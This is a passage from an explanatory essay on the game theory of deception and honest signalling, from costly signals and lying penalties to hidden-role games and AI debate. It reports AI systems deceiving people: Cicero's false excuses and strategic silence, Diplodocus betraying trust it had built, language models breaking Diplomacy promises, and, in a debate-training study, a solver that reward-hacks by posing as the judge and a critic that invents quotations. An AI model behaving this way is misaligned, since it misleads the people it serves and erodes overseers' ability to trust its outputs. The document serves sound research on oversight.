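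How often deception occurs also depends on what counts as deception. The philosopher Brian Skyrms counts a signal as deceptive if it benefits the sender by misleading the receiver. A signal can mislead by raising the probability of a false state or lowering that of the true one. *Comment on “Deception as Cooperation”* works through his main example, which has three states and three actions. In each of the first two states, the receiver gets 10 from the action that fits that state, 0 from the action that fits the other of the two, and 8 from a compromise. The sender gets 2 if the receiver takes the fitting action and 10 if the receiver takes the compromise.

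The sender therefore uses one signal for both states. The receiver can't tell the states apart, and since guessing would earn him 5 on average, he takes the compromise. This is deception by Skyrms's definition. In the first state, for instance, the signal makes the second state seem more likely, and the sender gains 8 while the receiver loses 2.

In his book *Signals*, Skyrms describes equilibria in which all signals are deceptive in this way, or "half-truths". He took this as an answer to Kant, who argued that universal lying would defeat itself. Fallis (2015), in *Skyrms on the Possibility of Universal Deception*, objects that these signals leave the receiver less well informed than he could have been but don't mislead him, and that Kant would not have called that deception.

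By Sobel's definition, the ambiguous signal in Skyrms's example is deceptive if the sender could instead have sent a signal that the receiver would take to mean the true state, but not if the only other signal means "the third state".

Martínez (2019), in *Deception as Cooperation*, argues that signals should not be judged one at a time. He treats the sender and receiver as jointly managing a channel from states to actions, with each wanting it to preserve different distinctions. A signal that does not distinguish two states may be part of a compromise that gives both sides' interests equal weight, yet it would still count as manipulative under Skyrms's definition.

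That is a good objection to calling every ambiguous signal exploitative, but it doesn't apply to the enemy at the fork. She and the traveller have no interests in common. He listens to her only because other strangers are friends, and her lie leaves him worse off than if he had asked nobody.

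## What can make honest messages pay?

An enemy at the fork can pass for a friend because she loses nothing by giving directions, the traveller can't check them before he sets off, and she may never meet him again. Changing any one of these conditions can give a sender a reason to be honest.

### Signals that cost some people more

In *Job Market Signaling*, Spence (1973) studied how employers can use education to tell which applicants are productive. This can work even if education teaches the applicants nothing useful, as long as less productive people find it harder.

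The lecture notes *Spence's Job Market Signaling Model* give a numerical version. Some workers produce 1 and others produce 2. Education of length *y* costs the less productive workers *y* and the more productive workers *y*/2. The employer pays 2 to anyone whose education reaches some level *y\** and 1 to everyone else, so reaching that level raises a worker's pay by 1. The less productive workers won't study that long if *y\** is at least 1, and the more productive workers will if *y\**/2 is at most 1. Any requirement between 1 and 2 therefore separates the two groups. If *y\** is 1.5, for example, reaching it costs a less productive worker 1.5, which is more than the rise in pay, but a more productive worker only 0.75.

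Because both kinds of worker gain the same from being thought productive, education has to cost the less productive ones more. If it cost both the same, any requirement that attracted the productive workers would attract the others too. When the gains differ, a signal can work even if it costs everyone the same. In the second job game, the demanding job is worth 2 points more than the undemanding one to an able Sally and only 1 point more to a less able one, so a course that cost every applicant 1.5 points would attract only the able. The interview coaching described earlier cost half a point, which was too little to keep anyone away.

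A signal like this deceives nobody, but it can be expensive. Suppose 30 percent of Spence's workers are the less productive kind. If nobody studied, the employer would pay everyone the average product, 1.7. With an education requirement of 1.5, the productive workers get 1.25 after subtracting the cost of their education, and the others get 1. Everyone is worse off, and the workers produce no more than before. But a productive worker who skipped education while the others still studied would get only 1. Autor (2016) concludes more generally that people may have a private incentive to convey information that isn't worth its cost to society. In Sally's case the course is worth its cost, because Rayco uses the information to put people in the right jobs. If Sally is able, she gets 0.5 instead of 0, and Rayco's average rises from 1.5 to 2.

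### A price on lying

Lying itself can also have drawbacks for the speaker. An auditor might punish the lie, a manager might spend time falsifying the accounts, or the speaker might dislike lying. Kartik (2008) found in *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* that such drawbacks can make people exaggerate and yet leave their listeners better informed.

A penalty for exaggeration can make messages informative, as an invented variant of the second job game shows. Applicants can call their ability low, high or outstanding. If exaggeration carries no penalty, they all say "outstanding" and Rayco learns nothing. Low-ability applicants also deceive Rayco, provided it would have believed them if they had admitted their low ability. If instead overstating ability by one step lowers an applicant's payoff by 0.2, and overstating it by two steps lowers it by 1.2, a low-ability applicant will no longer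 say "outstanding", because the demanding job is worth only 1 more to her than the undemanding one. An able applicant still can't get the demanding job by saying "high", because a low-ability applicant would accept a loss of 0.2 to say the same. So the able applicant says "outstanding", loses 0.2 and gets the demanding job.

The able half of the applicants still lie, but nobody deceives Rayco any longer, and the only penalties anyone incurs are the small ones.

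Kartik's own model uses the continuous scale of ability from Crawford and Sobel's. Sally claims an ability of *m*, and the penalty grows with the square of the lie:

Sally's loss = (*a* − θ − *b*)² + *k*(*m* − θ)²

Here *k* measures how heavily lies are penalized. In equilibrium, applicants below some cutoff each make a different claim, and Rayco works backwards from the claim to the true ability. A slightly higher claim would raise Rayco's estimate, which Sally wants, but it would also raise her penalty. She stops where the two balance, which gives

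*m* − θ = (*b*/*k*) × (1 − e^(−*km*/*b*))

The exaggeration is zero for an applicant with no ability and rises towards *b*/*k*, which is 0.2 when the bias *b* is 0.05 and *k* is 0.25.

| Sally's ability | Her claim | Job Rayco assigns |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.37 | 0.20 |
| 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 0.75 | 0.95 | 0.75 |
| Above 0.80 | 1 | 0.90 |

Honesty would be a mistake for Sally here. If her ability were 0.50 and she said so, Rayco would subtract the usual exaggeration and estimate it at 0.32.

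Applicants cannot claim more than 1, so everyone above 0.80 claims exactly 1, and Rayco gives them all the same job. Kartik proves that some of this pooling remains however heavy the penalty is.

Almost every applicant in this example lies, yet Rayco's expected loss is 0.0007, compared with 0.016 in the best equilibrium with free talk. Sally's expected loss also falls, from 0.018 when lies carry no penalty to 0.010 with the penalties included. Rayco also does better by listening to Sally than by letting her pick her own job, which would give it an expected loss of 0.0025. Kartik's calculations show that this holds at every bias once *k* is at least 0.25.

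A penalty can be too weak to help. If the bias is at least *k* + 1/4, all applicants claim an ability of 1 and Rayco learns nothing. Without a penalty, communication fails at a bias of 1/4, so a *k* of 0.25 doubles that threshold to 1/2.

Penalties also need someone to enforce them, and a receiver who pays for his own checks can't eliminate lying. Sobel illustrates this with a model by Madarász in which the receiver can audit a report at a cost. Suppose a product is equally likely to be good or bad. The seller gains 1 by calling it good, but she pays a fine of 2.5 if it is bad and the buyer audits her. The buyer loses the square of the error in his estimate of quality (1 for good, 0 for bad), and his audit cost is equally likely to be any amount from 0 to 0.5. In equilibrium, buyers audit 40 percent of favourable reports, which makes the expected fine equal to the gain from lying. Sellers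 of bad products lie 38 percent of the time. If they were all honest, buyers would stop auditing and lying would become profitable again.

Credulous receivers can discourage exaggeration, as a penalty for lying would. If some receivers take every claim literally, a large exaggeration may push them further than even the sender wants, so she exaggerates less. Kartik shows that his model covers this case even if the sender faces no fine for lying and doesn't dislike it. The cautious receivers then discount her claims correctly, but, as Sobel points out, the credulous ones are deceived.

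### Evidence and silence

When the sender can prove what she says, the receiver may not need to penalize anyone. *A Role for Cheap Talk in Disclosure* (Wu, 2022) traces this argument to Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom, who each published it in 1981. They considered a seller who can hide but not forge evidence about a product.

Suppose every applicant has a certificate stating her exact ability, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. She can show it or keep it to herself, and she wants Rayco's estimate to be as high as possible. If everyone kept quiet, Rayco would estimate 0.5, so applicants above 0.5 would show their certificates. The rest would then average 0.25, and those above 0.25 would do better by showing theirs. That would lower the average of the silent applicants to 0.125, and so on. Economists call this unravelling. It stops only when everyone except an applicant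 with an ability of 0 has shown her certificate, so Rayco is right to estimate 0 for anyone who stays silent.

Rayco can treat vague evidence the same way. If Sally proves only that her ability is between 0.3 and 0.8, Rayco should assume it is 0.3, since she would have shown more precise evidence if that helped her.

The argument requires Rayco to know that Sally has a certificate. Suppose, as in the earlier example with test results, that only a random share *p* of applicants have one and the rest can't prove that they don't. Applicants with certificates will show them if their ability is above some cutoff *c*. Rayco's estimate for a silent applicant must equal *c*, because an applicant at the cutoff is indifferent between showing her certificate and hiding it. The silent group contains everyone without a certificate, who average 0.5, and those hiding a poor one, who average *c*/2. Therefore

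*c* = [(1 − *p*)/2 + *pc*²/2] / [(1 − *p*) + *pc*], so *c* = √(1 − *p*) / (1 + √(1 − *p*))

If three quarters of applicants have certificates, the cutoff is 1/3. Half of the silent applicants have no certificate, and the other half are hiding one that shows an ability below 1/3. Rayco can't tell them apart, so it estimates an ability of 1/3 for all of them. The weak applicants gain, and able people who have no certificate lose. Even when 99 percent of applicants have certificates, those with an ability below 0.09 can still hide theirs. Wu cites work by Dye and others in which senders likewise reveal good news and conceal bad news.

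Evidence may also be too coarse to show which choice is best. In one of Wu's examples, a firm can hire a worker for its finance department, hire him for its accounting department or reject him. He prefers finance to accounting and accounting to rejection. Half of all workers are unskilled, a quarter are financial analysts and a quarter are accountants. A skilled worker has a degree, but it doesn't show which skill he has. The firm gains 1 from a good match and loses 2 from a bad one, so it would reject a worker who only talked or only showed his degree.

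A degree and a request for a department can together get the worker hired. Suppose a financial analyst shows his degree and asks for finance, while an accountant shows his and asks for either department with equal probability. A worker with a degree who asks for finance is then an analyst with probability 2/3. The firm is indifferent between hiring and rejecting him, and it hires him half the time. It always hires a worker with a degree who asks for accounting. Both requests are worth the same to the worker, so he has no reason to change what he says. Because the degree rules out unskilled workers, few enough conflicts remain for talk to convey something about the others.

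### The threat to stop listening

If a fact becomes known only after the decision, the sender may still tell the truth to protect her future influence. Kivinen and Kuzmics have in mind a minister who depends on a permanent official for advice. The following game uses the payoffs from their simplest example, with the official's listed first.

| | Minister approves | Minister rejects |
|---|---|---|
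| Project is good | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Project is bad | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |

The official wants every project approved. Two thirds of projects are bad, and only she knows which. In a single conversation she would recommend them all, so the minister ignores her and rejects everything. He is right two thirds of the time, and her payoff is zero. If she were honest and he believed her, he would always be right and her average payoff would be 1/3.

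Now suppose they meet repeatedly, a new project comes up each time, and the minister learns afterwards whether it was good. He follows the "fool me once" strategy and stops listening for good once he catches her in a lie. Let δ be the weight she puts on the next round compared with the current one, which can also stand for the chance that there will be another round. When a project is bad, a lie wins her 1 now and nothing later. Honesty wins her nothing now and an average of 1/3 in each later round. She will be honest if

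δ/3 + δ²/3 + δ³/3 + … = δ / [3(1 − δ)] ≥ 1, which gives δ ≥ 3/4

If a share α of projects is bad, the condition becomes δ ≥ 1/(2 − α). When 90 percent of projects are bad, she must value the next round at least 0.91 times as much as this one, because honesty gets her so few approvals.

Honesty is also harder to sustain if some lies go unnoticed. If the minister discovers only half of them, δ must be at least 6/7, or about 0.86, when two thirds of projects are bad. If both know which round is the last, the threat fails. She would lie in the last round, so he would ignore her then whatever she had done before. Honesty in the round before would therefore gain her nothing later, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Even without a known last round, the threat won't restrain an enemy who builds trust in order to betray it.

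A deeper problem with the threat is that carrying it out hurts both of them. If the minister carries it out after a lie, he will be right two thirds of the time, when he could be right every time by forgiving her. She would also prefer to start again. But if she expects him to forgive her, she has no reason to fear being caught. Kivinen and Kuzmics compare the minister to a parent who has threatened never to believe a child again but doesn't really want to follow through.

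They therefore look for equilibria that are weakly renegotiation-proof, a concept from Farrell and Maskin. In such an equilibrium, the two players never reach a point where both would rather switch to another part of the same plan. They prove that the receiver's payoff then stays a fixed amount below what full honesty would give him, however patient the players are. This holds whenever the receiver has a single best action in each state, no two states share the same best action, and the sender sometimes wants him to do something else.

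The official and the minister can still do better than babbling, but he has to share the benefit of her honesty. Suppose she is always truthful and he approves every good project and a quarter of the bad ones. She averages 1/2 and he is right 5/6 of the time. If she lies, he punishes her for a while by following only half of her recommendations to approve. She then can't average more than 1/2, even by recommending everything. If she tells the truth during the punishment, he is still right 5/6 of the time, so he doesn't lose by punishing her.

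He can get close to 5/6 this way but can't exceed it. Suppose he wanted to be right a larger share *v* of the time. Their payoffs add up to at most 4/3, so she would average at most 4/3 − *v* in normal times. For the punishment to be as good for him as normal times, he would have to follow her recommendations with probability at least 3*v* − 2. She could then average at least 3*v* − 2 by recommending everything. For any *v* above 5/6, that is more than she gets in normal times, so she would prefer to be punished.

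In this equilibrium, the minister knowingly approves some bad projects in return for honest advice, which gives the official a future worth protecting. The result depends on the minister being unable to punish her without hurting himself. Kivinen and Kuzmics give an example in which the receiver can do so, and full honesty survives renegotiation. They also assume that the official is the minister's only source of information. If he could replace her with someone equally knowledgeable, he would have much less reason to forgive her.

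A setting can therefore support honest messages in several ways, each with its own requirements. Penalties work only if someone can detect lies and has a reason to look for them. Disclosure works only if the fact can be checked and the receiver knows that the sender can prove it. Repetition works only if lies eventually come out and the sender has enough to lose in future dealings. Costly signals can work without any of these conditions, but they require a costly action that is worthwhile only for a sender with good news.

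## What changes when there are more than two parties?

The proof that talk is useless between pure opponents applies only to games with exactly two players. In a three-player zero-sum game, any two players may be able to gain by working together, because their gain comes from the third.

### A pact against a third player

Suppose three shops, run by Ann, Ben and Cal, compete for a fixed number of customers. Ann and Ben agree to stop poaching each other's customers and go after Cal's instead. The invented payoffs below show how many thousands of customers Ann, Ben and Cal gain or lose, in that order.

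| | Ben keeps the pact | Ben breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Ann keeps the pact | 1, 1, −2 | −3, 3, 0 |
| Ann breaks it | 3, −3, 0 | −1, −1, 2 |

The three payoffs always add up to zero. But Ann's and Ben's payoffs add up to 2 if both keep the pact, 0 if one breaks it and −2 if both do, so the game between those two is mixed-motive. Each gains 1 if both keep the pact, but would gain 2 more by breaking it, whatever the other does. If both break it, they lose customers to Cal.

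A promise to keep the pact is therefore no more credible than Susan's promise to work hard in Farrell and Rabin's joint project. Repeating the game can make the promise more credible. If a betrayal would end the pact for good, Ann compares a gain of 1 in every round with a gain of 3 now and a loss of 1 in every later round. She keeps her word if she values the next round at least half as much as the current one. But if the pact succeeds, Cal will eventually have no customers left, and Ann and Ben will then be pure opponents. If both can see which round will be the last, their cooperation unravels as the official's honesty did.

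Cal also has a reason to talk. If he persuades Ann that Ben is about to betray her and she breaks the pact first, he loses nothing instead of 2. He would want to tell her this whether or not it was true, so she learns nothing from his warning alone.

Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Resolve Alliance Dilemmas in Many-Player Zero-Sum Games*, found that two players in a three-player zero-sum game can often face a social dilemma, where they would do better by cooperating but greed or fear stands in the way. They generated 1,000 random games with two actions per player and tried various fixed strategies for the third player. In 54 percent of the games, at least one of those strategies left the other two in such a dilemma.

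In a three-player game that Hughes and colleagues call Matching, fear of switching alone can keep two players from forming an alliance. The players share a prize equally, except that anyone who chooses differently from the other two gets nothing. If the third player always chooses heads, the other two can get half the prize each by both choosing tails, but whoever switches to tails alone gets nothing. Simple learning agents settled on heads and a third of the prize each. Hughes and colleagues got agents to form alliances by letting them sign binding contracts, which cheap talk by definition cannot provide.

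### Diplomacy

The board game Diplomacy puts seven players in Ann's position. Each controls a European power before the First World War. In every round, players negotiate privately in pairs, then all reveal their troop movements simultaneously. Their agreements are not binding. *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (2025) describes the game as zero-sum, though players still need coalitions.

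In 2022 Meta introduced Cicero, a program that combined a language model with a planning system and played Diplomacy at a human level. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu et al., 2026) includes an account of it by Markus Zijlstra, an expert player who worked on its development. Cicero's designers made its messages match its planned moves, so it generally did not lie about what it was going to do. The strategic reason Zijlstra gives is that each lie makes the other player less trusting, so lies work only if a player uses them sparingly.

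Cicero still misled people. When it was about to attack an ally, any honest message would have given the plan away, so a filter rejected all the candidate messages and Cicero sent nothing. In Sobel's terms, this silence was deception without a lie. In the next round, Cicero would often apologise for not seeing the other player's message in time. Zijlstra presumes it picked up this excuse from its training data. The excuse was false, but matching messages to plans didn't prevent it because it was a statement about the past. People often accepted the excuse and went on cooperating, provided Cicero hadn't already used it on them.

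Meta's other program, Diplodocus, played a version of the game in which players couldn't talk. In one game against Zijlstra, it moved into his territory, then seemed to make amends by repeatedly supporting his units in ways that had no tactical value. When he began to cooperate and left himself slightly exposed, it immediately launched a crippling attack. Diplodocus profited from trust it had built earlier, like the enemy who gives good directions at the first fork.

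Later language models play Diplomacy without special training. In *Democratizing Diplomacy*, Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2025) had four models play France in eight games each and used another model to compare their promises with their next orders. Gemini 2.5 Flash broke 35 percent of its promises, Kimi K2 broke 51 percent, and the other two fell in between. Each model broke most of its promises to support another player's units or join an attack, but at most 30 percent of its promises to stay neutral.

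A model that broke a promise may not have been lying. It may have changed its mind after speaking or made a mistake in its orders. In the study's main comparison of models, the game rejected 6 to 14 percent of their orders as invalid. The rates of broken promises show that the models' promises were poor guides to their actions, but not how often the models intended to break them.

Duffy and colleagues also tested whether lies work. They set up a position in which every other power saw Turkey as an enemy, and told the model playing Turkey to win them over by a particular method. Lies and sincere apologies did markedly better than appeals to reason, empathy or fairness. But lies succeeded only 11 percent of the time, and one small model played all the powers Turkey was trying to persuade.

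### Hidden-role games

In Diplomacy, everyone knows that every other player is a competitor. In a hidden-role game such as Werewolf, players belong to two strictly opposed teams, but most don't know who is on which. *Exploring Multi-Player Social Games as Verifiable Training Grounds for Large Language Models* (2026) uses a version in which two werewolves, who know each other's identity, face four villagers. Each night the werewolves choose a victim, and each day all the survivors talk and then vote to eliminate someone. One villager, the Seer, can check one player's role each night. The villagers win if they eliminate both werewolves, and the werewolves win once the villagers no longer outnumber them.

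In the game Werewolf, most speakers are on a villager's side, but she doesn't know which ones, so she has to listen to everyone. A werewolf can exploit this by lying to her.

One accusation shows how far. Mia is a villager with no special role, and nobody has died yet. Two of the other five players are werewolves, so if she votes at random she has a 40 percent chance of picking one. Ada then announces that she is the Seer and that she checked Ben last night and found him to be a werewolf. Suppose that a Seer who finds a werewolf always says so, and that no other villager claims to be the Seer. Each werewolf makes a false claim of this kind with probability *f*, accusing one of the four villagers at random. Before Ada speaks, the two ways in which Mia could come to hear this accusation have the following probabilities:

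Ada is the Seer, she checked Ben, and he is a werewolf: 1/5 × 1/5 × 1/2 = 0.02

Ada is a werewolf, Ben is not, and she picks him to accuse: 2/5 × *f* × 3/4 × 1/4 = 0.075*f*

The probability that the accusation is true is therefore 0.02 / (0.02 + 0.075*f*).

| How often werewolves make a false claim | Probability that Ben is a werewolf | Mia's best vote | Chance that her vote is right |
|---|---|---|---|
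| 10% | 73% | Ben | 73% |
| 20% | 57% | Ben | 57% |
| 40% | 40% | Ada | 60% |
| 100% | 21% | Ada | 79% |

The accusation always helps Mia, because exactly one of Ada and Ben must be a werewolf, but a lie can still succeed. If werewolves make false claims less than about 27 percent of the time, Mia should believe Ada, and she will vote against an innocent player whenever Ada is lying. If they lie more often, she should vote against Ada instead. Lies hurt Mia most when their frequency is near this threshold, where she is unsure whom to believe.

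The real Seer could contradict a false claim, but the werewolves would then know whom to kill next. Honest players therefore also have reason to hide what they know, which makes them harder to distinguish from liars.

### Language models with hidden roles

In *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems*, Milkowski and Weninger (2026) ran 1,100 text-only games of Among Us, a hidden-role game. Crewmates win by finishing their tasks or by voting out every impostor. Impostors kill crewmates and win once as many impostors as crewmates remain. Each game had four to eight players, all controlled by the language model Llama 3.2. At each meeting, the players discussed for three rounds and then voted.

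Another language model, Gemini, sorted the deceptive statements into types and classed 91.2 percent as equivocation, meaning vague or noncommittal talk that misleads without being clearly false. An impostor might say, for example, that it had been near the storage room but hadn't really seen what happened. Gemini classed 2.2 percent as outright falsehoods and 0.7 percent as concealment, and could not classify the rest. Games with more ejections also had more equivocation, which fits the idea that agents became more evasive as suspicion grew.

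Impostors won substantially more often than crewmates, but no type of deception predicted who won. The number of impostors and how often the group voted someone out mattered a great deal, while the amount of discussion made almost no difference.

These results don't show that lying is useless in such games, because the agents told so few outright lies that the study could hardly have detected a benefit. It also had no comparison games in which impostors were unable to deceive. Gemini also labeled some statements by crewmates as equivocation, though crewmates had no killings to hide, so some of what it counted as deception may just have been vague talk. The agents' heavy use of equivocation may be particular to Llama 3.2, a model from 2024. Milkowski and Weninger suggest that safety training discourages false statements much more than evasion.

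*WOLF* (2025), a study of the game Werewolf, found a similar advantage for the hidden team. The werewolves won 70 of 100 games, the villagers won 10, and 20 ended without a winner. The agents labelled 69.4 percent of their own statements as deceptive, but not all of these were lies, because villagers also used the label when they hedged or left something out of caution.

Listeners gave werewolves an average suspicion score of 53.3 percent and the Seer, who is on the villagers' side, 55.1 percent, so these agents apparently couldn't tell their best-informed ally from an enemy. By contrast, a villager in Mia's position could gain from an accusation because she knew how often each kind of player would make one.

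### When rivals reveal the truth

Courts and newspapers rely on another three-party arrangement, in which two opponents each try to persuade a third party, who decides. Whether this brings out the truth depends on what the opponents can prove and what they want.

In the earlier case, Sally has a certificate showing her exact ability, between 0 and 1. Suppose Rayco is naive and estimates 0.5 whenever it sees no certificate. Sally will show hers only if her ability is above 0.5, so Rayco will overrate her whenever her ability is lower. Now suppose Rita, who is after the same job, has a copy of Sally's certificate and wants Rayco to think as little of Sally as possible. Rita will show it whenever Sally's ability is below 0.5. Between them they always reveal Sally's ability, so Rayco doesn't need to work out what silence means.

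This is an instance of a result in Milgrom and Roberts's *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*. Gentzkow and Kamenica summarise the condition as requiring that, whatever the facts are, some sender wants them known. Two friends of Sally's would not meet it, because both would hide the same bad certificates. Milgrom and Roberts also found that competition may be unnecessary if the decision maker is sophisticated and well informed about the senders' interests. If he is not, competition alone is generally not enough.

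Evidence is often expensive to produce, and a second sender can then leave Rayco worse off, even if the two senders are opponents. *Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2026) studies senders who each have their own evidence about the same question. If Sally keeps quiet to save the cost of proving a moderately good result, Rayco will think less of her than she deserves. When another sender also provides evidence, she can expect it to correct part of Rayco's mistake, so she has less reason to pay for her own. Rayco gains the other sender's evidence but loses some of Sally's, and the loss can outweigh the gain. If hiding evidence costs money instead, as when regulators fine companies for it, each sender discloses more because of the other.

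### When nobody can prove anything

Battaglini (2002) showed in *Multiple Referrals and Multidimensional Cheap Talk* that two experts can reveal everything even through cheap talk when the facts have more than one dimension.

In a made-up example, a mayor has to decide how much to spend on roads and on parks. A builder and a gardener both know that the right amounts are 5 million for roads and 3 million for parks. The builder wants 2 million more than that for roads, and the gardener wants 2 million more for parks. Each one's loss is the sum of the squared differences between the amounts spent and the amounts he wants.

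The mayor should ask the builder about parks and the gardener about roads. If both are honest, the builder's loss is 2² = 4. If he exaggerated the needs of the parks by 1 million, his loss would be 4 + 1 = 5, because the lie would distort the parks budget, on which he agrees with the mayor, without changing the roads budget. The gardener has the same reason to be honest about roads. More generally, Battaglini's method lets each expert influence the decision only in a direction in which he has no bias.

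Miura (2012) points out in *Strategic Communication Games* that a second dimension also gives experts more room to compromise with each other. The builder and the gardener could agree to exaggerate each other's needs by 1 million. Spending would be 6 million on roads and 4 million on parks. Each expert would lose 2 instead of 4, and the mayor would lose 2 instead of nothing.

But each expert would do even better by breaking this agreement. If the builder told the truth about parks while the gardener exaggerated about roads, the builder would lose 1 and the gardener 5. The experts are in the same position as Ann and Ben, with the mayor in Cal's place. In a single meeting, the mayor gets the truth because neither expert can trust the other to lie. If they advise her repeatedly, they may be able to keep the agreement.

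Battaglini's method can also fail when the experts speak in turn, because the second hears what the first has said. According to Miura, the method then works only in a special case. He shows that with two dimensions, full honesty is possible in this setting if and only if the experts' biases point in sufficiently different directions.

The builder and the gardener are useful to the mayor because both want spending to vary with the facts. But suppose that in a trial, the claimant wants the judge to say "yes" and the defendant wants her to say "no", whatever the facts. Both can say anything without penalty, and the judge can't check any of it. However she responds to each pair of statements, the two sides are playing a zero-sum game over how likely she is to say "yes". The available statements and the payoffs are the same whether or not the claimant is right, so in equilibrium "yes" is equally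 likely in both cases, and the judge could do just as well without hearing either side.

Such a contest favours the truth only if the facts affect which arguments the two sides can make or how well those arguments survive checking. If length or confidence also sways the judge, both sides will compete on those too.

### AI debate

AI debate is an attempt to use this kind of rivalry to supervise AI systems that know more than their supervisors. In 2018, Irving and colleagues proposed that two AI systems argue about a question in front of a judge, who could be a person or a weaker model. They hoped that a true answer would be easier to defend than a false one against an equally able opponent looking for flaws.

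Debate has worked fairly well with human judges. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked people about unfamiliar scientific and technological developments before and after they read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. The participants' accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 percent. When a single AI adviser argued for one answer, which might be right or wrong, accuracy didn't improve. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) reports a similar contrast for claims about COVID-19, where final accuracy was 70.1 percent after debates and 60.0 percent after one-sided advice.

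AI judges benefit less reliably from debate. In Carro and colleagues' experiments, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85 to 90 percent, while Claude Sonnet 4's appeared to fall from 85 to 79 percent. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, suggest an explanation. They tested five pairs of models on programming and logic problems. The stronger model in each pair proposed and criticised answers, and the weaker one judged. Adding a critic helped in three pairs, where the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers and the judge checked the critic's objections. In the other two, the critic had no clear advantage, and the judge tended to treat its objections as testimony and checked less itself. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, but the pattern fits the argument about the two advocates, since a critic can help only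 if the judge can test what it says.

The models in these experiments had not been trained to win debates. In the strongest recent test, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) did include such training. They had one model both solve mathematics problems and criticise its own solutions. A weaker model judged each solution eight times. The solver's reward was the share of verdicts in its favour, and the critic's was the remaining share, so the two roles were strictly opposed. The researchers used the right answers only to measure the results.

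Without a critic, the solver learned to fool the judge, and its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. It began writing comments in which it posed as the judge, and by 60 percent of the way through training it did so in almost every solution. With a critic, the judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer and the solver kept its accuracy. The solver's best accuracy was 74.7 percent with a critic, 72.6 percent without one, and 77.3 percent when the researchers rewarded correct answers directly. Debate therefore closed about 45 percent of the gap between the last two, but the more important gain was that accuracy didn't collapse.

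This success depended on limiting what the critic could do. In early trials without a word limit, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. Kenton and colleagues think that debate training probably leads players to fool the judge unless designers restrict the players. They limited critiques to 150 words, which prevented this but left less room to explain subtle errors.

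The critic's reward affected its behavior more than its instructions did. In one version, the researchers instructed the critic to confirm correct solutions, and early in training it often did. By the end it rarely conceded anything, because objecting earned it more reward. When the researchers weakened the judge, the critic began to bluff by inventing quotations from the solution and falsely claiming that the solver had misread the question. The judge often believed it. Letting the solver reply made the judge more reliable again, though the solver also began using capital letters and accusations in its replies.

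Even with the weakened judge, the solver became more accurate for a time. But mathematics may be a favourable case, because each problem has a definite answer that a judge can try to work out. Kenton and colleagues expect that without such an answer, a judge may find it much harder to tell a persuasive argument from a sound one.

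## Do people lie as the theory predicts?

Economists study how people play these games by paying volunteers to play them for points worth money. The researcher sets how far the players' interests agree by choosing how many points each outcome earns. In *Numeric vs natural language messages in experimental cheap talk games*, Minozzi and Woon (2025) conclude from 25 years of such experiments that senders pass on less information as their interests move away from the receivers', as Crawford and Sobel's model predicts. They also conclude that the model's equilibria poorly predict the messages people send and the actions they take. Senders usually reveal more than they would in equilibrium, and receivers rely more on what they hear, a pattern economists call overcommunication.

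### When interests partly agree

Crawford describes an experiment by Wang, Spezio and Camerer in which the sender saw a number from 1 to 5 and reported a number to the receiver, who then chose a number. The receiver earned most by choosing the true number. The sender earned most if the receiver chose the true number plus a bias of 0, 1 or 2. With no bias, behaviour did not differ significantly from complete honesty and complete trust. With a bias of 1 or 2, senders exaggerated, but their messages were still more truthful than in any equilibrium.

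*An Experimental Study of Strategic Information Transmission* (Dickhaut, McCabe and Mukherji, 1995) was the first direct test of Crawford and Sobel's predictions. The experiment had four states and four actions, and senders could name a single state or a range. As the bias grew, receivers matched the state less often and earned less. *Strategic Information Transmission: A Survey of Experiments and Theoretical Foundations* (Blume, Lai and Lim, 2017) reports that the behaviour fitted several equilibria when the bias was small but none when it was larger.

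With four actions, however, a receiver who has learned nothing is equally happy to choose 2 or 3. If he chooses 2 after hearing "2" and 3 after hearing "3", he seems to trust the sender when he may only be breaking a tie. Cai and Wang (2003), in *Overcommunication and Bounded Rationality in Strategic Information Transmission Games*, avoided this problem. Their senders saw 1, 3, 5, 7 or 9, and receivers chose any whole number from 1 to 9, so 5 was always the single best choice for a receiver who had learned nothing. A receiver earned 110 points for an exact match and fewer the further off he was. The sender was scored the same way on the receiver's choice, but with the true number plus the bias as the target. No two people played each other more than once.

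The table compares the most informative equilibrium with what people did. A correlation of 1 means that two numbers rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means they show no such tendency.

| Bias | State and message: predicted, actual | Message and action: predicted, actual | State and action: predicted, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.00, 0.92 | 1.00, 0.97 | 1.00, 0.88 |
| 1.2 | 0.75, 0.90 | 0.87, 0.92 | 0.87, 0.83 |
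| 2 | 0.50, 0.73 | 0.71, 0.79 | 0.71, 0.62 |
| 4 | 0, 0.39 | 0, 0.54 | 0, 0.21 |

Every correlation fell as the bias rose. At a bias of 4, where the only equilibrium is babbling, messages still carried information and receivers still responded to them. At biases of 1.2 and 2, senders revealed more and receivers trusted more than equilibrium predicts, but receivers' actions followed the true number no better than predicted. Cai and Wang attribute this to mismatched pairs, in which a receiver subtracts the bias from an honest sender's messages or believes an exaggerator's.

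Overcommunication can occur even when most messages are false. In Cai and Wang's data for a bias of 4, 78 percent of messages overstated the true number, 16 percent were accurate and 6 percent understated it, excluding rounds in which the number was already 9. Receivers discounted these claims, but not enough. When the message was "7", the true number averaged 4.1 and receivers' choices averaged 4.8.

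In theory, a known bias makes messages vague but does not let senders benefit from lying. These senders did gain by exaggerating, because many receivers did not discount the messages as the theory assumes. Senders averaged 37 points, compared with 29 in the babbling equilibrium. Receivers averaged 66, when they could have expected about 72 by ignoring every message and choosing 5.

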